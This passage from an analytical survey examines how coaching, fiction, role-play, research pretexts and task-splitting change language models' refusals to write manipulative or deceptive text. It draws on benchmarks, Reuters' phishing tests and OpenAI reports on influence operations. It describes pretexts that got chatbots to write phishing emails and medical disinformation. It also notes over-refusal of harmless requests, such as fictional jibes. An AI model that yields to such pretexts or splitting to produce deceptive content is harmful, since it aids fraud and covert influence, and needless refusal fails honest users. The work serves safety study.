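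The coaching framing is a poor way to get unlabelled text. GPT-5.5 produced it far more readily when the prompt named no fallacy and mentioned no campaign, refusing 2% of those requests and writing unlabelled text in 91% of its replies. Kanke suggests that a named fallacy gives the model something to label. The text was also different, though. Models asked simply to dodge a claim mostly changed the subject and seldom attacked the opponent.

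No people checked the judges' decisions, and the two judges, both models, can make the same mistake. They agreed on 98.9% of refusals and 97.9% of labels. They also agreed on 94.7% of soft refusals, but that figure is misleading because soft refusals are rare, and two judges who almost always answered "no" would usually agree anyway. They scored only 0.45 on a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kanke treats the finer categories as provisional. The main results on coaching are more reliable, since they depend mostly on refusals and labels, which are easy to spot.

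### What the design cannot separate

The coaching framing gives the model a role, mentions students, states a purpose, and asks for an example, whereas the plain request asks for a reply to an opponent. The campaign framing identifies the user and implies an audience of voters. Kanke acknowledges that role, output format, named target and stated intent vary together, and therefore attributes the effect to the structure of the request as a whole.

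Only the ad hominem prompts had to name an opponent, who is fictional. The matching prompts for whataboutism and red herrings named nobody, so models may have refused ad hominem attacks because of the name rather than because they consider that fallacy worse. But the coaching version kept the name, so the name cannot explain why the refusals disappeared.

Another of Kanke's prompts let the model choose which fallacy to use. It named the opponent but mentioned no students, coach or educational purpose, and no model refused more than 1.3% of the time. Claude had refused nearly every plain request for an ad hominem attack, yet when it could choose, it picked ad hominem more often than either alternative, although 75.5% of its replies included disclaimers that undercut them. A teaching purpose is evidently not necessary to prevent these refusals. Perhaps the list of definitions made the prompt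 look like a textbook exercise, or the models had learned to refuse direct orders to attack someone and did not recognise an optional attack.

The coaching framing also helps explain the labels. GPT-5.5 wrote clean text in only 1% of its replies when it could choose, so it tends to label its fallacies even without students to teach. DeepSeek and Grok wrote clean text more than 99% of the time when they could choose, but added labels when the prompt cast them as coaches. The prompt may have had this effect because it gave them students to teach, or because people tend to introduce an example by saying what it is an example of.

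A better experiment would vary these features separately. It could assign the coaching role without mentioning students, mention students without assigning the role, and ask for an example with neither. Testing every combination of the three features would take eight versions of each prompt.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested edits of this kind on eight models, using requests for help with research misconduct. Changing the user's goal from misleading people to improving the document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of requesting it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%, although some of the responses counted as refusals may just have answered "no" to the question.

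The study tested the stated goal with only 13 edited prompts, so it could have missed an effect of several points, though probably not one as large as the coaching effect on ad hominem attacks. If models treat unfair debating the way they treat misconduct, asking for an example may have contributed more to the coaching effect than mentioning students. However, the goal tested was improving a document, and a model might give more weight to teaching students.

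### Classroom framings elsewhere

Other recent tests of persuasive writing mostly leave teaching out. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with requests for social media posts promoting claims from state-backed outlets. None of its four framings was educational. Models complied most with the direct request, so adding a role or a story does not always make a model more likely to comply.

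The closest comparison comes from computer security. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks involving real software flaws, and experts rated how much the answer to a task would help an attacker. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers added a sentence claiming that the user was working on a lab assignment. This hardly changed the behavior of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky tasks fell from 54.5% to 20.8%, while it helped with safe tasks as often as before. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky task either way, but the share of safe tasks it helped with fell from 53.4% to 37.0% when the sentence was added.

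Claiming to be a student therefore made one model more permissive and another less helpful to people with harmless requests. The mechanism may differ from the one in DeflectBench. In the main test by Saebo and colleagues, 99.5% of the refusals from closed models came from the provider's content filter or an automatic switch to another model, rather than the model's own reply. An honest student who mentions her assignment may therefore trigger a filter that reacts to the extra sentence. The results also make it unsafe to assume the coaching effect extends to newer models. Kanke tested only four models, in English, with a single message each.

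### Bypass or proper answer

DeflectBench can be read as showing that the coaching framing bypassed a safeguard. Claude almost always declined to attack a named person, but it wrote the attack every time the prompt mentioned students, whom it could not verify. The reply contains the attack, and the user can delete the label above it. If the developer wanted to keep such attacks from people who would use them, the safeguard failed.

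Kanke's published numbers suggest that when Claude and GPT-5.5 complied, they almost always wrote the fallacy the user had requested. Claude's replies matched the requested fallacy 52.7% of the time, and 52.7% of all its replies to those prompts, including refusals, contained any fallacy. GPT-5.5's two figures are also nearly identical to each other. Kanke reports that the models substituted a different fallacy about half the time when they complied, which would weaken the reading above, but this seems to count refusals as mismatches.

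On the other reading, the models correctly answered a different and legitimate request. A teacher who asks for an example of a fallacious attack also wants an explanation of what is wrong with it, so the label is part of the request. The best evidence for this reading is that DeepSeek and Grok, which had no refusals to overcome, also began labelling their fallacies under the coaching framing. If the framing had only made the models less cautious, these two would have had no reason to add labels. Their behaviour is consistent with adapting the answer to the task, even if they were responding to the word "example" rather than to the students' needs.

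A researcher can test whether a reframed request is really milder by grading the answer against the original request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) did this for a broader set of harmful requests and found that most of the answers were still harmful. Kanke's judges recorded whether a fallacy was present, not whether a coached attack would serve a campaigner as well as a plain one. That comparison could be made with the attacks from DeepSeek and Grok, which wrote hundreds of both kinds, but Claude wrote too few plain ones.

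The two readings also imply different standards for a good refusal. *EduGuardBench* (2025), which tests models in the role of teachers, gives its lowest grade to refusals that hint at a workaround, such as asking for a fictional story. By that standard, a model refuses badly if it declines to write a smear but offers a classroom example instead. If the classroom example is a different and legitimate product, however, the offer is helpful because it gives an honest teacher what she needs.

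Which reading is right depends on what the plain refusal was for. If the developer wants the model not to take part in deceiving anyone, a label is enough, at least until someone removes it, but a label does very little to keep the text itself out of circulation. Trying to suppress the text makes little sense for a jibe at a fictional debater about the World Cup, because anyone could write it unaided and it would hurt nobody, so the plain refusal looks like the mistake there. It does make sense for a terrorist recruiting pamphlet, and OpenAI's 2025 ban on writing them, with or without a disclaimer, fits that aim.

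## Role-play and fiction

A label identifying a text as a smear is useful in teaching but would ruin a scene in a novel. Fiction therefore gives people an honest reason to ask for manipulative text without labels or disclaimers, which is the same form a propagandist would want.

People use "role-play" and "fiction" for three different arrangements. In the first, the model plays a persuader and addresses a real reader, such as when a company has it chat with customers as an influencer. In the second, it writes a story in which a character makes a speech, so the speech has a speaker, a setting and listeners. In the third, a user asks for a free-standing text, such as an email, and says it is for a novel, though the reply may contain no story.

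### Asserting and pretending to assert

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, asked how novelists can write untrue sentences without lying. He began with the rules for assertion. People who assert something commit themselves to its truth and to believing it. They must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it must not already be obvious to everyone in the conversation. A newspaper reporter who breaks these rules has made a mistake, lied or wasted the reader's time. None of these rules applies to the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in 1916, so Murdoch made no mistake if the officer never existed.

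Searle concluded that Murdoch was pretending to assert, without intending to deceive. A man who pretends to be President Nixon to get past the White House guards is deceiving them, but a man who does it in a game of charades is deceiving nobody. Fiction is like charades in that writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments, while the words keep their ordinary meanings.

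A fictional frame does not change the text itself. On Searle's account, a writer of fiction only pretends to make assertions but really does write the sentences, and only the writer's intention marks them as fiction, not their grammar or meaning. If someone copies a speech from a novel and posts it online, readers get the same words without the convention that made them harmless.

Fiction can also contain real claims. Searle took the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. He also pointed out that Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Sherlock Holmes to Paddington Station by an impossible route, because the stories are set in the real London. And a story can convey a serious message that it never states. A novel could therefore spread a slander about a real minority even if all the speakers were invented characters.

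On this account, a character's speech is a pretence, as in charades, as long as the reader knows it belongs to a story. Whether a model playing an influencer deceives anyone depends on the audience. Someone who asked for a practice opponent knows the model is pretending, but a customer who takes the influencer for a real person is deceived. A user who says an email is for a novel is making an ordinary assertion about what will happen to the email, not a fictional one, and it can be a lie.

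Searle was explaining what writers are responsible for, not how their words affect readers, so his theory isn't enough to decide which texts a model should write. But it suggests that much of fiction's safety comes from readers knowing that it is fiction.

### A speech, a poster and a letter

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a demagogue's speech. Readers of the novel will know who the speaker is, what he wants and what happens to the people who believe him. A speech against an invented people in an invented country has little use outside the book. A speech that accuses a real minority of real crimes would work just as well at a rally, and it may do some harm even inside the novel, because the minority is real there too. The model could suggest an invented minority, which would suit a fantasy novel but not a historical novel about Germany in the 1930s.

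A propaganda poster in a video game has no narrator to comment on it. Players learn from the rest of the game that the regime is lying, but the poster makes sense without the game, and they can share a picture of it with people who have never played. As with the speech, most of the risk comes from references to real people and causes. But a slogan is so short that a propagandist could easily write one himself, so refusing to write it prevents very little.

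The scam letter in a thriller is the hardest case because it would work just as well on a real person, who wouldn't know it was written for a novel. The novelist also often doesn't need the full letter, since a few lines and the victim's reaction can convince readers that the victim fell for it. Some thrillers do print whole documents, so a request for a complete letter isn't proof of bad faith, even though most scenes don't need one.

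In all three cases, the story makes a text safer only to the extent that the text loses its persuasive force without it. A test of fictional framings must therefore examine what remains when the story is removed, but most available tests measure something simpler.

### Giving the persuader a role

Kowal and colleagues tested roles for a model that addresses a reader directly. They reran the whole of APE on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the line that presents the conversation as a research study with one of five roles:

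- an online debater;
- a chatbot in a peer support forum;
- a virtual influencer;
- a guide to controversial topics;
- a digital strategist for a political campaign.

Some of these descriptions were openly manipulative. The guide, for example, was supposed to steer users' conclusions through selective framing.

The roles made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost identically in all five. GPT-4o varied somewhat more and tried to persuade most often as the guide to controversial topics, especially by the third round.

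If a stated research purpose and a role lower refusals equally, swapping one for the other would not change the refusal rate, even though both work. This is a serious concern for GPT-4o, which already argued for most of the clearly harmful statements. It is less of a concern for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused nearly all of them despite the research purpose, and the roles removed hardly any of those refusals.

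Every version of the prompt still stated the harmful belief in full and told the model to argue for it as hard as it could. None of the roles made the request more acceptable, since a campaign strategist has no better reason than anyone else to argue for torture. The result is little evidence about roles that would give the model an innocent reason to write the text, and no evidence about stories.

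### Personas and state propaganda

InfoOps Bench tests a persona on real propaganda. Quelle and colleagues run a system that collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts the claims, and a model rates from 1 to 10 how harmful each would be if it were false and many people believed it. Another model checks the claims against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. Each week the researchers test the models on 50 claims, concentrating on the most harmful. Claims that the check found to be true don't count towards the scores.

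The researchers put each claim in four prompts. The simplest is a request for a social media post. In the most elaborate, they tell the model to play a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner, imitating a propagandist who expects a refusal and prepares a cover story. None of the prompts mentions disinformation or the claim's source.

A judge model then reads the reply. Quelle and colleagues count it as compliance if it keeps the claim at full strength or makes it worse, for instance by inventing details. In July 2026, compliance across the four prompts ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral. Model size did not explain the spread. Mistral's three models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all complied about 90% of the time.

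A request to rewrite the claim produced the least compliance. The persona produced more, but on average still less than a direct request for a post.

Quelle and colleagues give this order without a compliance rate for each prompt, so the persona could have raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. The overall rates limit how much it can have helped with the most cautious models. Each prompt accounts for about a quarter of the replies, so even if all of Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance had come from the persona, the persona's rate with that model would have been about 36%.

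A model can also score low on compliance without refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it kept the claim at full strength in only 44.5% of its replies and toned it down in another 35.4%. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in more than half of its replies but complied in only 13.2%. Perhaps the rewriting prompt scored lowest because rewriting a claim gives a model an easy chance to soften it. The judge agreed with human labels on compliance 92.3% of the time. That is accurate enough for the large differences between models, but a small difference between prompts could partly reflect the judge's errors.

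### Research and novel pretexts

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), reporters asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when a request made the fraud obvious, but all of them wrote deceptive emails after mild coaxing or a simple pretext, such as that a researcher or a novelist needed the text. In one test, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek refused to write fake messages from the IRS and from banks, then wrote them when the reporter said they were for research.

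Saying the text was for a novel worked less reliably. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused one request made on behalf of a novelist, then granted it minutes later in new conversations, while Claude and Gemini refused it consistently. In another conversation, Meta AI still refused after the reporter first mentioned a novel, but complied when he mentioned it again.

It is hard to tell how much of this the pretexts caused. Grok refused one openly fraudulent request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new conversation with no pretext. GPT-5 refused a request, then complied after a polite follow-up that gave no reason. Gemini turned down a reporter who said he was a phishing researcher, but on the same day helped another who was asking on a researcher's behalf. Reuters described individual exchanges and did not test how often each chatbot complied when reporters simply repeated the plain request.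 Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be due to luck or persistence.

In an informal test that the University of Technology Sydney published in 2025, Tian and Rizoiu found that a commercial model refused to write disinformation about Australian political parties but complied when they presented the task as a simulation.

### What happened when people received the emails

Reuters then worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to test whether the emails would fool anyone. The reporters had generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Heiding and Lermen (2025) report the trial in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They recruited 108 older volunteers in California for what they described as a behavioural study on emails, and sent each volunteer between one and three of the nine. Twelve people clicked on a link, which took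 them to a page explaining the study.

That is 11% of the volunteers, most of whom had more than one chance to click. They clicked on 12 of 268 emails, or 4.5%. Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from clients of the security company Proofpoint, who sent millions of simulated scam emails to their own employees and fooled them 5.8% of the time. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, so the closer comparison is with the 4.5%, which is slightly lower.

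Meta AI's 91 emails drew eight clicks, Grok's 83 drew three, and Claude's 22 drew one. Nobody clicked on DeepSeek's 40 or ChatGPT's 33. These numbers are too small to rank the chatbots, and Reuters says the trial was not meant to do so. Even the overall click rate is uncertain, because data from 108 people are compatible with anything from about 6% to 18%.

The trial's click rate could be too high or too low. The reporters chose the most convincing emails, as a criminal would, which raised it. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which probably made them more careful. A click is also only the first step of a fraud, and nobody in the trial had the chance to hand over money.

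The 11% also doesn't measure how well *recovered* text works. At least one of the emails came from a request that used writing a novel as a pretext, and an 85-year-old retired doctor clicked on it. But Heiding and Lermen print another email from the trial that Meta AI wrote without refusing, although the request openly said that the aim was to cheat people. The trial shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that some people fall for, but not whether the emails that needed a pretext were better or worse than those that didn't.

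### Separating fiction from role-play

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested role-play and fiction separately in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In November 2025, they used the public websites of six chatbots to request support for six false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Thirty prompts were direct requests, thirty used "characterization", which presumably means giving the chatbot a character to play, and thirty used "fictionalization", or placing the request in a story. Two of the researchers read every reply and never disagreed.

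| Disinformation in 30 replies | Direct | Characterization | Fictionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |
| Grok (4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |

The counts clearly show that Gemini's refusals were brittle. It never produced disinformation when asked directly but almost always did under either framing. Although each prompt was run only once, chance can't plausibly explain a change from 0 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. A tester who used only direct requests would have ranked Gemini level with Claude.

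Asking Grok to play a character cut its disinformation from 19 replies to 10, while asking it for a story raised the number to 25. It helps to separate the two framings because an experiment that combined them would have found almost no effect. Meta AI produced more disinformation when playing a character (28 replies) than when writing a story (24), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

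Modi and colleagues counted a reply only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer. This standard is close to clean compliance, so the counts leave out labelled and soft replies that a propagandist could have edited. But the researchers did not check whether the fictional replies would be useful outside their stories. If a reply contains only a fictional quack's promise to cure cancer, it includes the false claim but may offer little to copy. The study is therefore a better measure of whether fiction weakens models' refusals than of whether it recovers usable persuasive writing.

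The zeros for Claude and ChatGPT show that a chatbot can refuse to write disinformation even when the request is framed as fiction. But these chatbots may also refuse harmless fiction, which Modi and colleagues did not test. They could have asked, for example, for a scene in which a doctor argues with a patient who believes one of these claims. A chatbot that refused every story about quack medicine would also have scored zero, and would have been useless to an honest novelist. The result may also depend on more than the model. Copilot runs on an OpenAI model too, though a slightly older one than ChatGPT's, and it produced disinformation in 60 of its 90 replies. The two services may use different filters and instructions as well as different models.

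### Villains that are not very good at it

A model that agrees to write a manipulative character may still do it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told models to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, as an expert actor would. Other models scored the performances, deducting points whenever a character acted inconsistently with his described traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

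Models lost the most points on traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and often wrote subtle schemers as merely aggressive. This would matter to a propagandist, for whom a character who quietly misleads is much more useful than one who shouts threats. If the same pattern holds for persuasive writing in general, a fictional framing may recover a cruder text than the one the model refused to write.

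The gap is smaller than it sounds, however. The scoring formula deducts about half a point for a minor inconsistency, so villains had roughly one more minor inconsistency per performance than paragons, assuming dialogues of equal length. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, but they did not compare any model with a version that lacked it, and their own figures give some reason to doubt the explanation. Grok 4's score fell by 0.56 points from flawed heroes to egoists, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.48. In the health study, the two models were at opposite ends of the range for direct requests, with Grok producing disinformation 19 times and Claude never. If safety training were the main cause, Claude's score should have fallen more than Grok's. Schemers may simply be harder to play because what they say differs from what they want.

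### When a role removes a refusal

Roles and stories made a large difference in some of these tests and very little in others. This may be because a role matters mainly when the plain request names something objectionable, but none of the studies was designed to test this.

This explanation fits the two results that seem to conflict most. The reporters' plain requests named a fraud, and a research project or a novel gave the chatbot a different reason to write the same email. In InfoOps Bench, the plain request was for a social media post and named no bad purpose, so there was nothing for the persona to hide. An elaborate story about an influencer may even have made the request look more suspicious. DeflectBench also fits, because coaching mainly removed refusals of the one fallacy that models usually refused on a plain request.

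This is partly because a framing has little to recover where plain requests succeed. But that doesn't explain the results on InfoOps Bench, where several models withheld the claim most of the time and the persona still did no better than the direct request. The further explanation is that models respond more to the *naming* of a wrong than to the wrong itself.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* supports that part. It used 270 research scenarios, each written in four versions that ranged from openly dishonest to thoroughly disguised. Eight models refused 85% of the most open versions and 33% of the most disguised. When the researchers asked the same models whether granting a disguised request would be misconduct, they answered correctly 91% of the time. That figure slightly overstates their ability to recognize misconduct, because they also saw it in about a quarter of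 the harmless requests. The study varied how openly a request described the misconduct, but did not add a role or a story.

The APE role test is evidence against the simple version of the explanation. Its prompts named terrible things, and the roles still did not get Llama 3.1 8B to argue for them. The explanation could still hold if the role must also make the objectionable part look innocent. A novel can make a scam letter look innocent, since thrillers contain scams, but a job as a political strategist does not make arguing for mass murder look innocent. This amendment makes the explanation harder to refute, because someone has to judge what looks innocent and could easily make that judgment after seeing the results.

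Grok's drop from 19 to 10 in the health study is also hard to explain. The direct prompts openly sought disinformation, so if giving Grok a character to play had any effect, it should have raised the number. Neither framing worked on Claude or ChatGPT, so a named wrong and an innocent story may be necessary for recovery but are not sufficient.

Assigning a model any role at all might also reduce refusals, whatever the request says. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reran a classic psychology experiment in which participants divide rewards between members of two groups, with models as the participants. Models refused much less often when assigned either of two personalities than when assigned none. The study could not establish whether the personalities mattered or whether a name alone would have had the same effect. Dividing rewards is very different from writing propaganda, but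 if a name alone were enough, the effect would not depend on hiding an objectionable purpose.

A fairly small experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could request the same persuasive letter with and without a story, and with and without naming the harmful purpose, repeating each of the four versions many times. If the explanation is right, the story will lower refusals only when the request names the purpose. If the story lowers them just as much when the request omits it, the fictional setting itself is the more likely cause.

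## Splitting a campaign into ordinary writing tasks

A user can split a campaign by asking for a leaflet today and a few social media comments tomorrow, without ever mentioning the campaign. Each request can be completely truthful, so the model has no cover story to doubt. A framing, by contrast, adds something to the request, such as a classroom or a novel, to give the model a reason to write the text.

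Someone running a covert campaign may split the work without thinking about refusals. People usually ask for one text at a time because that is how they write.

### The texts of a town-hall campaign

Suppose a council is about to vote on closing a library, and some residents organise against it. They need a leaflet, a short speech, a letter to the local paper, a few social media posts, a translation for some neighbours, and a weekly summary for their committee. A chat model has no reason to refuse any of these tasks.

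Now suppose the company that owns the café opposite the library fears losing customers and hires an agency to make the opposition look bigger than it is. The agency needs the same six things, and could even copy the residents' leaflet word for word. Its campaign is deceptive because it hides who is paying and uses forty accounts to pose as unconnected residents who don't exist. Readers think forty neighbours care about the library, and can't discount the comments as coming from a company with a stake in the outcome. None of this appears in the leaflet, so a model could check every sentence for accuracy and fairness and still miss the deception.

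Some of the agency's requests might look different from those of a residents' group, which seldom needs forty comments in forty voices or a life story for an invented neighbour. But a group might want sample posts for its members to adapt, and a request for one comment looks the same from either user.

Splitting also makes it harder to say what counts as recovery. If a model refuses to plan the agency's campaign but then writes its leaflet, the user still doesn't have the plan. Splitting recovers something only if the pieces together do the job of what the model refused.

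### Asking for the pieces

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) divided an operation into four stages and tested whether models would write the text for each: the opening of a news article, a profile for a social media account, a post complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. Their test, DisElect, has 2,200 prompts they class as malicious. Half concern false information about voting in British towns, such as a changed election date or the claim that a library card is valid voter ID. The other half concern 50 real members of Parliament, with claims such as an arrest for drug possession. The prompts for profiles, posts and replies also assign the writer left-wing or right-wing views. Another 50 prompts are harmless questions about elections.

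The 13 models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Most models complied, and only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any part of the test. Together, the models refused 6.8% of the voting prompts and 12.4% of those about politicians. They also gave many replies that neither refused nor did what the prompt asked, such as a neutral post instead of a complaint. The five oldest models produced most of these replies and most of the incoherent ones, which suggests that the cause was a lack of skill more than caution.

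Williams and colleagues report that the few models that refused malicious prompts also refused harmless ones. That holds for Llama 2 and Gemma, but Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of the harmless questions, so a model could refuse some of a campaign's writing tasks and still answer ordinary questions about elections. The harmless prompts asked for information while the malicious ones asked for writing, which makes the comparison uneven. A model that explains how to register to vote may still refuse to write an honest complaint about a polling station that has moved. Testing this would have required giving the models the same writing tasks about true events.

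The refusals also depended on factors unrelated to deception. The three models that refused most all declined more often when the writer had right-wing views. They also refused false accusations against women more often than against men, and against Labour politicians more often than against Conservatives. They differed in which stage of the voting operation they refused.

Many of the prompts in DisElect are barely malicious, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily a bad result. The design implies that 200 of the 2,200 prompts were only requests for a profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a named town. One of the four claims about politicians was that they had approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues describe much of the content as anodyne and don't claim that models should refuse it.

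The voting prompts differ because a false election date can make the first person who believes it miss the vote, even if only one account posts it and uses its owner's real name. A model that knows the voter ID rules can recognise the library-card claim as false and refuse to write it, but it can't refuse to write a profile for that reason. DisElect thus combines texts that are harmful in themselves with texts that do harm only as part of an operation, and its overall refusal rate covers both. The wide range of scores on InfoOps Bench shows that some newer models are much more selective about the first kind.

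### Whether the pieces pass as human

An operation that poses as local residents needs texts that seem to come from people. Williams and colleagues tested whether model-written texts could pass as human, using 2,340 participants in the United Kingdom split equally among three experiments. At each of the four stages, participants read 15 texts from one model mixed with 15 written by people, and labelled each as human or AI.

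For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled the AI texts as human more than half the time on average. Texts by Llama 3 (62%) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%) were labelled as human more often than texts written by people. The models did worst in the experiment about a changed date for local elections in London, averaging 44%, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about a politician. Even the two best models did not beat the human writers in the election experiment.

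Someone who guessed at random would label about half the AI texts as human, so a score near 50% means that participants could hardly tell the difference. The score doesn't measure whether they trusted the texts or found them persuasive. The texts were also very short. The researchers chose prompts that models rarely refused, but Llama 2 and Gemma still refused some, and participants easily recognised the refusals as AI.

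Participants saw 15 texts from the same model together, so they could compare them. Models whose texts were more alike tended to fool fewer people, especially in the election-date experiment. Someone who reads a single comment under a news story can't make that comparison, though the operator of the website that hosts all forty comments can.

The researchers also estimated, based on the prices of a commercial content service, that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from human writers and 30 cents from Gemini. These figures cover only the drafting. An operation also has to build accounts, keep platforms from removing them, and get people to read its posts.

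### A refused plan and an edited report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. After Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan an operation to discredit her. ChatGPT refused the request, which laid out nearly the whole campaign at once, including the target, the lines of attack and the use of fake accounts.

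At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same operation. The report covered five of the six topics in the original draft and left out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model, and found matching hashtags and memes online.

It isn't clear whether another model took over the planning. The user claimed in a separate report that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models. But that claim was about the teams' wider work, and OpenAI could not confirm it. The user's draft was already detailed when ChatGPT refused to improve it, so the officials may not have needed a model to finish the plan.

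The refusal was not brittle, since ChatGPT did not give the user the plan in another form, but the operation still went ahead. Meanwhile, the user had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what he called "cyber special operations", covert work against the government's critics at home and abroad. Editing a report is ordinary office work, but unlike the innocent-looking library leaflet, these reports openly described fake accounts and harassment. The model apparently treated planning an operation and editing a report about one as different kinds of request.

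Refusing to edit such reports would hinder the operators very little, since officials can write their own. It might also have left OpenAI knowing less, because much of what the company learned about these operations came from text the user pasted in.

The operation against Takaichi attracted little attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and its most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. By the user's count, platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The user also recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments.

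### What operators ask a chat model to write

Most of the requests in OpenAI's cases are much more ordinary than a request for a plan to discredit a politician. In one operation, users in several countries defended a Russian man whom Argentine police had arrested as an alleged cult leader. They had ChatGPT translate articles from Russian into Argentine Spanish, then write comments on those articles for other accounts to post. In another, a user probably in Russia produced long articles on African politics. Many of the operation's articles appeared under the name of an academic who seems not to exist.

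OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) already described operators who used the company's models to produce more text with fewer language errors and to write replies to their own posts. Those replies serve the same purpose as the fourth stage of DisElect.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. The comments themselves may have been fair, and an American worried about her own bill could have asked ChatGPT for the same ones. The operators also had ChatGPT extract usernames and format data for worksheets, tasks that reveal even less about a user's purpose. ChatGPT refused when they asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese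 dissident.

OpenAI depends on the data centres that the campaign criticised, so it might be tempted to make the criticism look foreign. But the evidence of deception concerns false identities and concealed locations, and it would be just as strong if every comment about electricity prices were true.

ChatGPT contributed even less to the campaign behind the fake Israeli institute, where OpenAI found it had produced only isolated promotional posts. Copied academic articles did more to make the institute look credible, and they made up 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled. The operators could have copied these even if a chat model had refused to help them.

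An operation can also split work among people who don't know what they are working on. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, concerns a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company's finding that local employees "conducted research tasks in good faith". These employees could meet colleagues, ask questions and look up their employer, but they apparently still didn't know they were working for Russians. A chat model that receives one request usually has far less information.

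### Text and distribution

OpenAI's February report describes a case close to a natural experiment, in which a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven tweets with one prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed was seen over 150,000 times on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed was seen 57 times on an account with 827. OpenAI inferred that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

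That seems right, although the evidence is one batch of tweets whose wording differed. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers but received about 2,600 times as many views, so its follower count doesn't explain the whole gap. Better wording, or a platform that recommends popular posts to more people, could account for the rest.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, likewise said in 2024 that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with the main challenge, distribution (KQED, *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*).

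The October 2026 cases mostly support him. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that campaigns which placed stories in established media reached more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. The Russian group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for its superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of its work. But its operation had the widest reach of any OpenAI had found. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its impact at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6.

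The Iranian operation, which OpenAI rated 4, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to help pitch and polish articles. Small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve a few years earlier. Better writing can win distribution when an editor decides what to publish, but it may not win much of an audience. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions, according to Johnson.

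All of this evidence comes from operations that OpenAI caught, and more careful operators may use chat models differently. Some of it comes from operators' reports to their bosses, which the operators have reason to exaggerate. The Russian group claimed credit for events it had not caused.

### The argument from combining permitted outputs

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, offer a general reason why judging each reply separately can't be enough. They consider a developer who divides all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text. The filter makes no mistakes. They argue that a user can get a forbidden text anyway:

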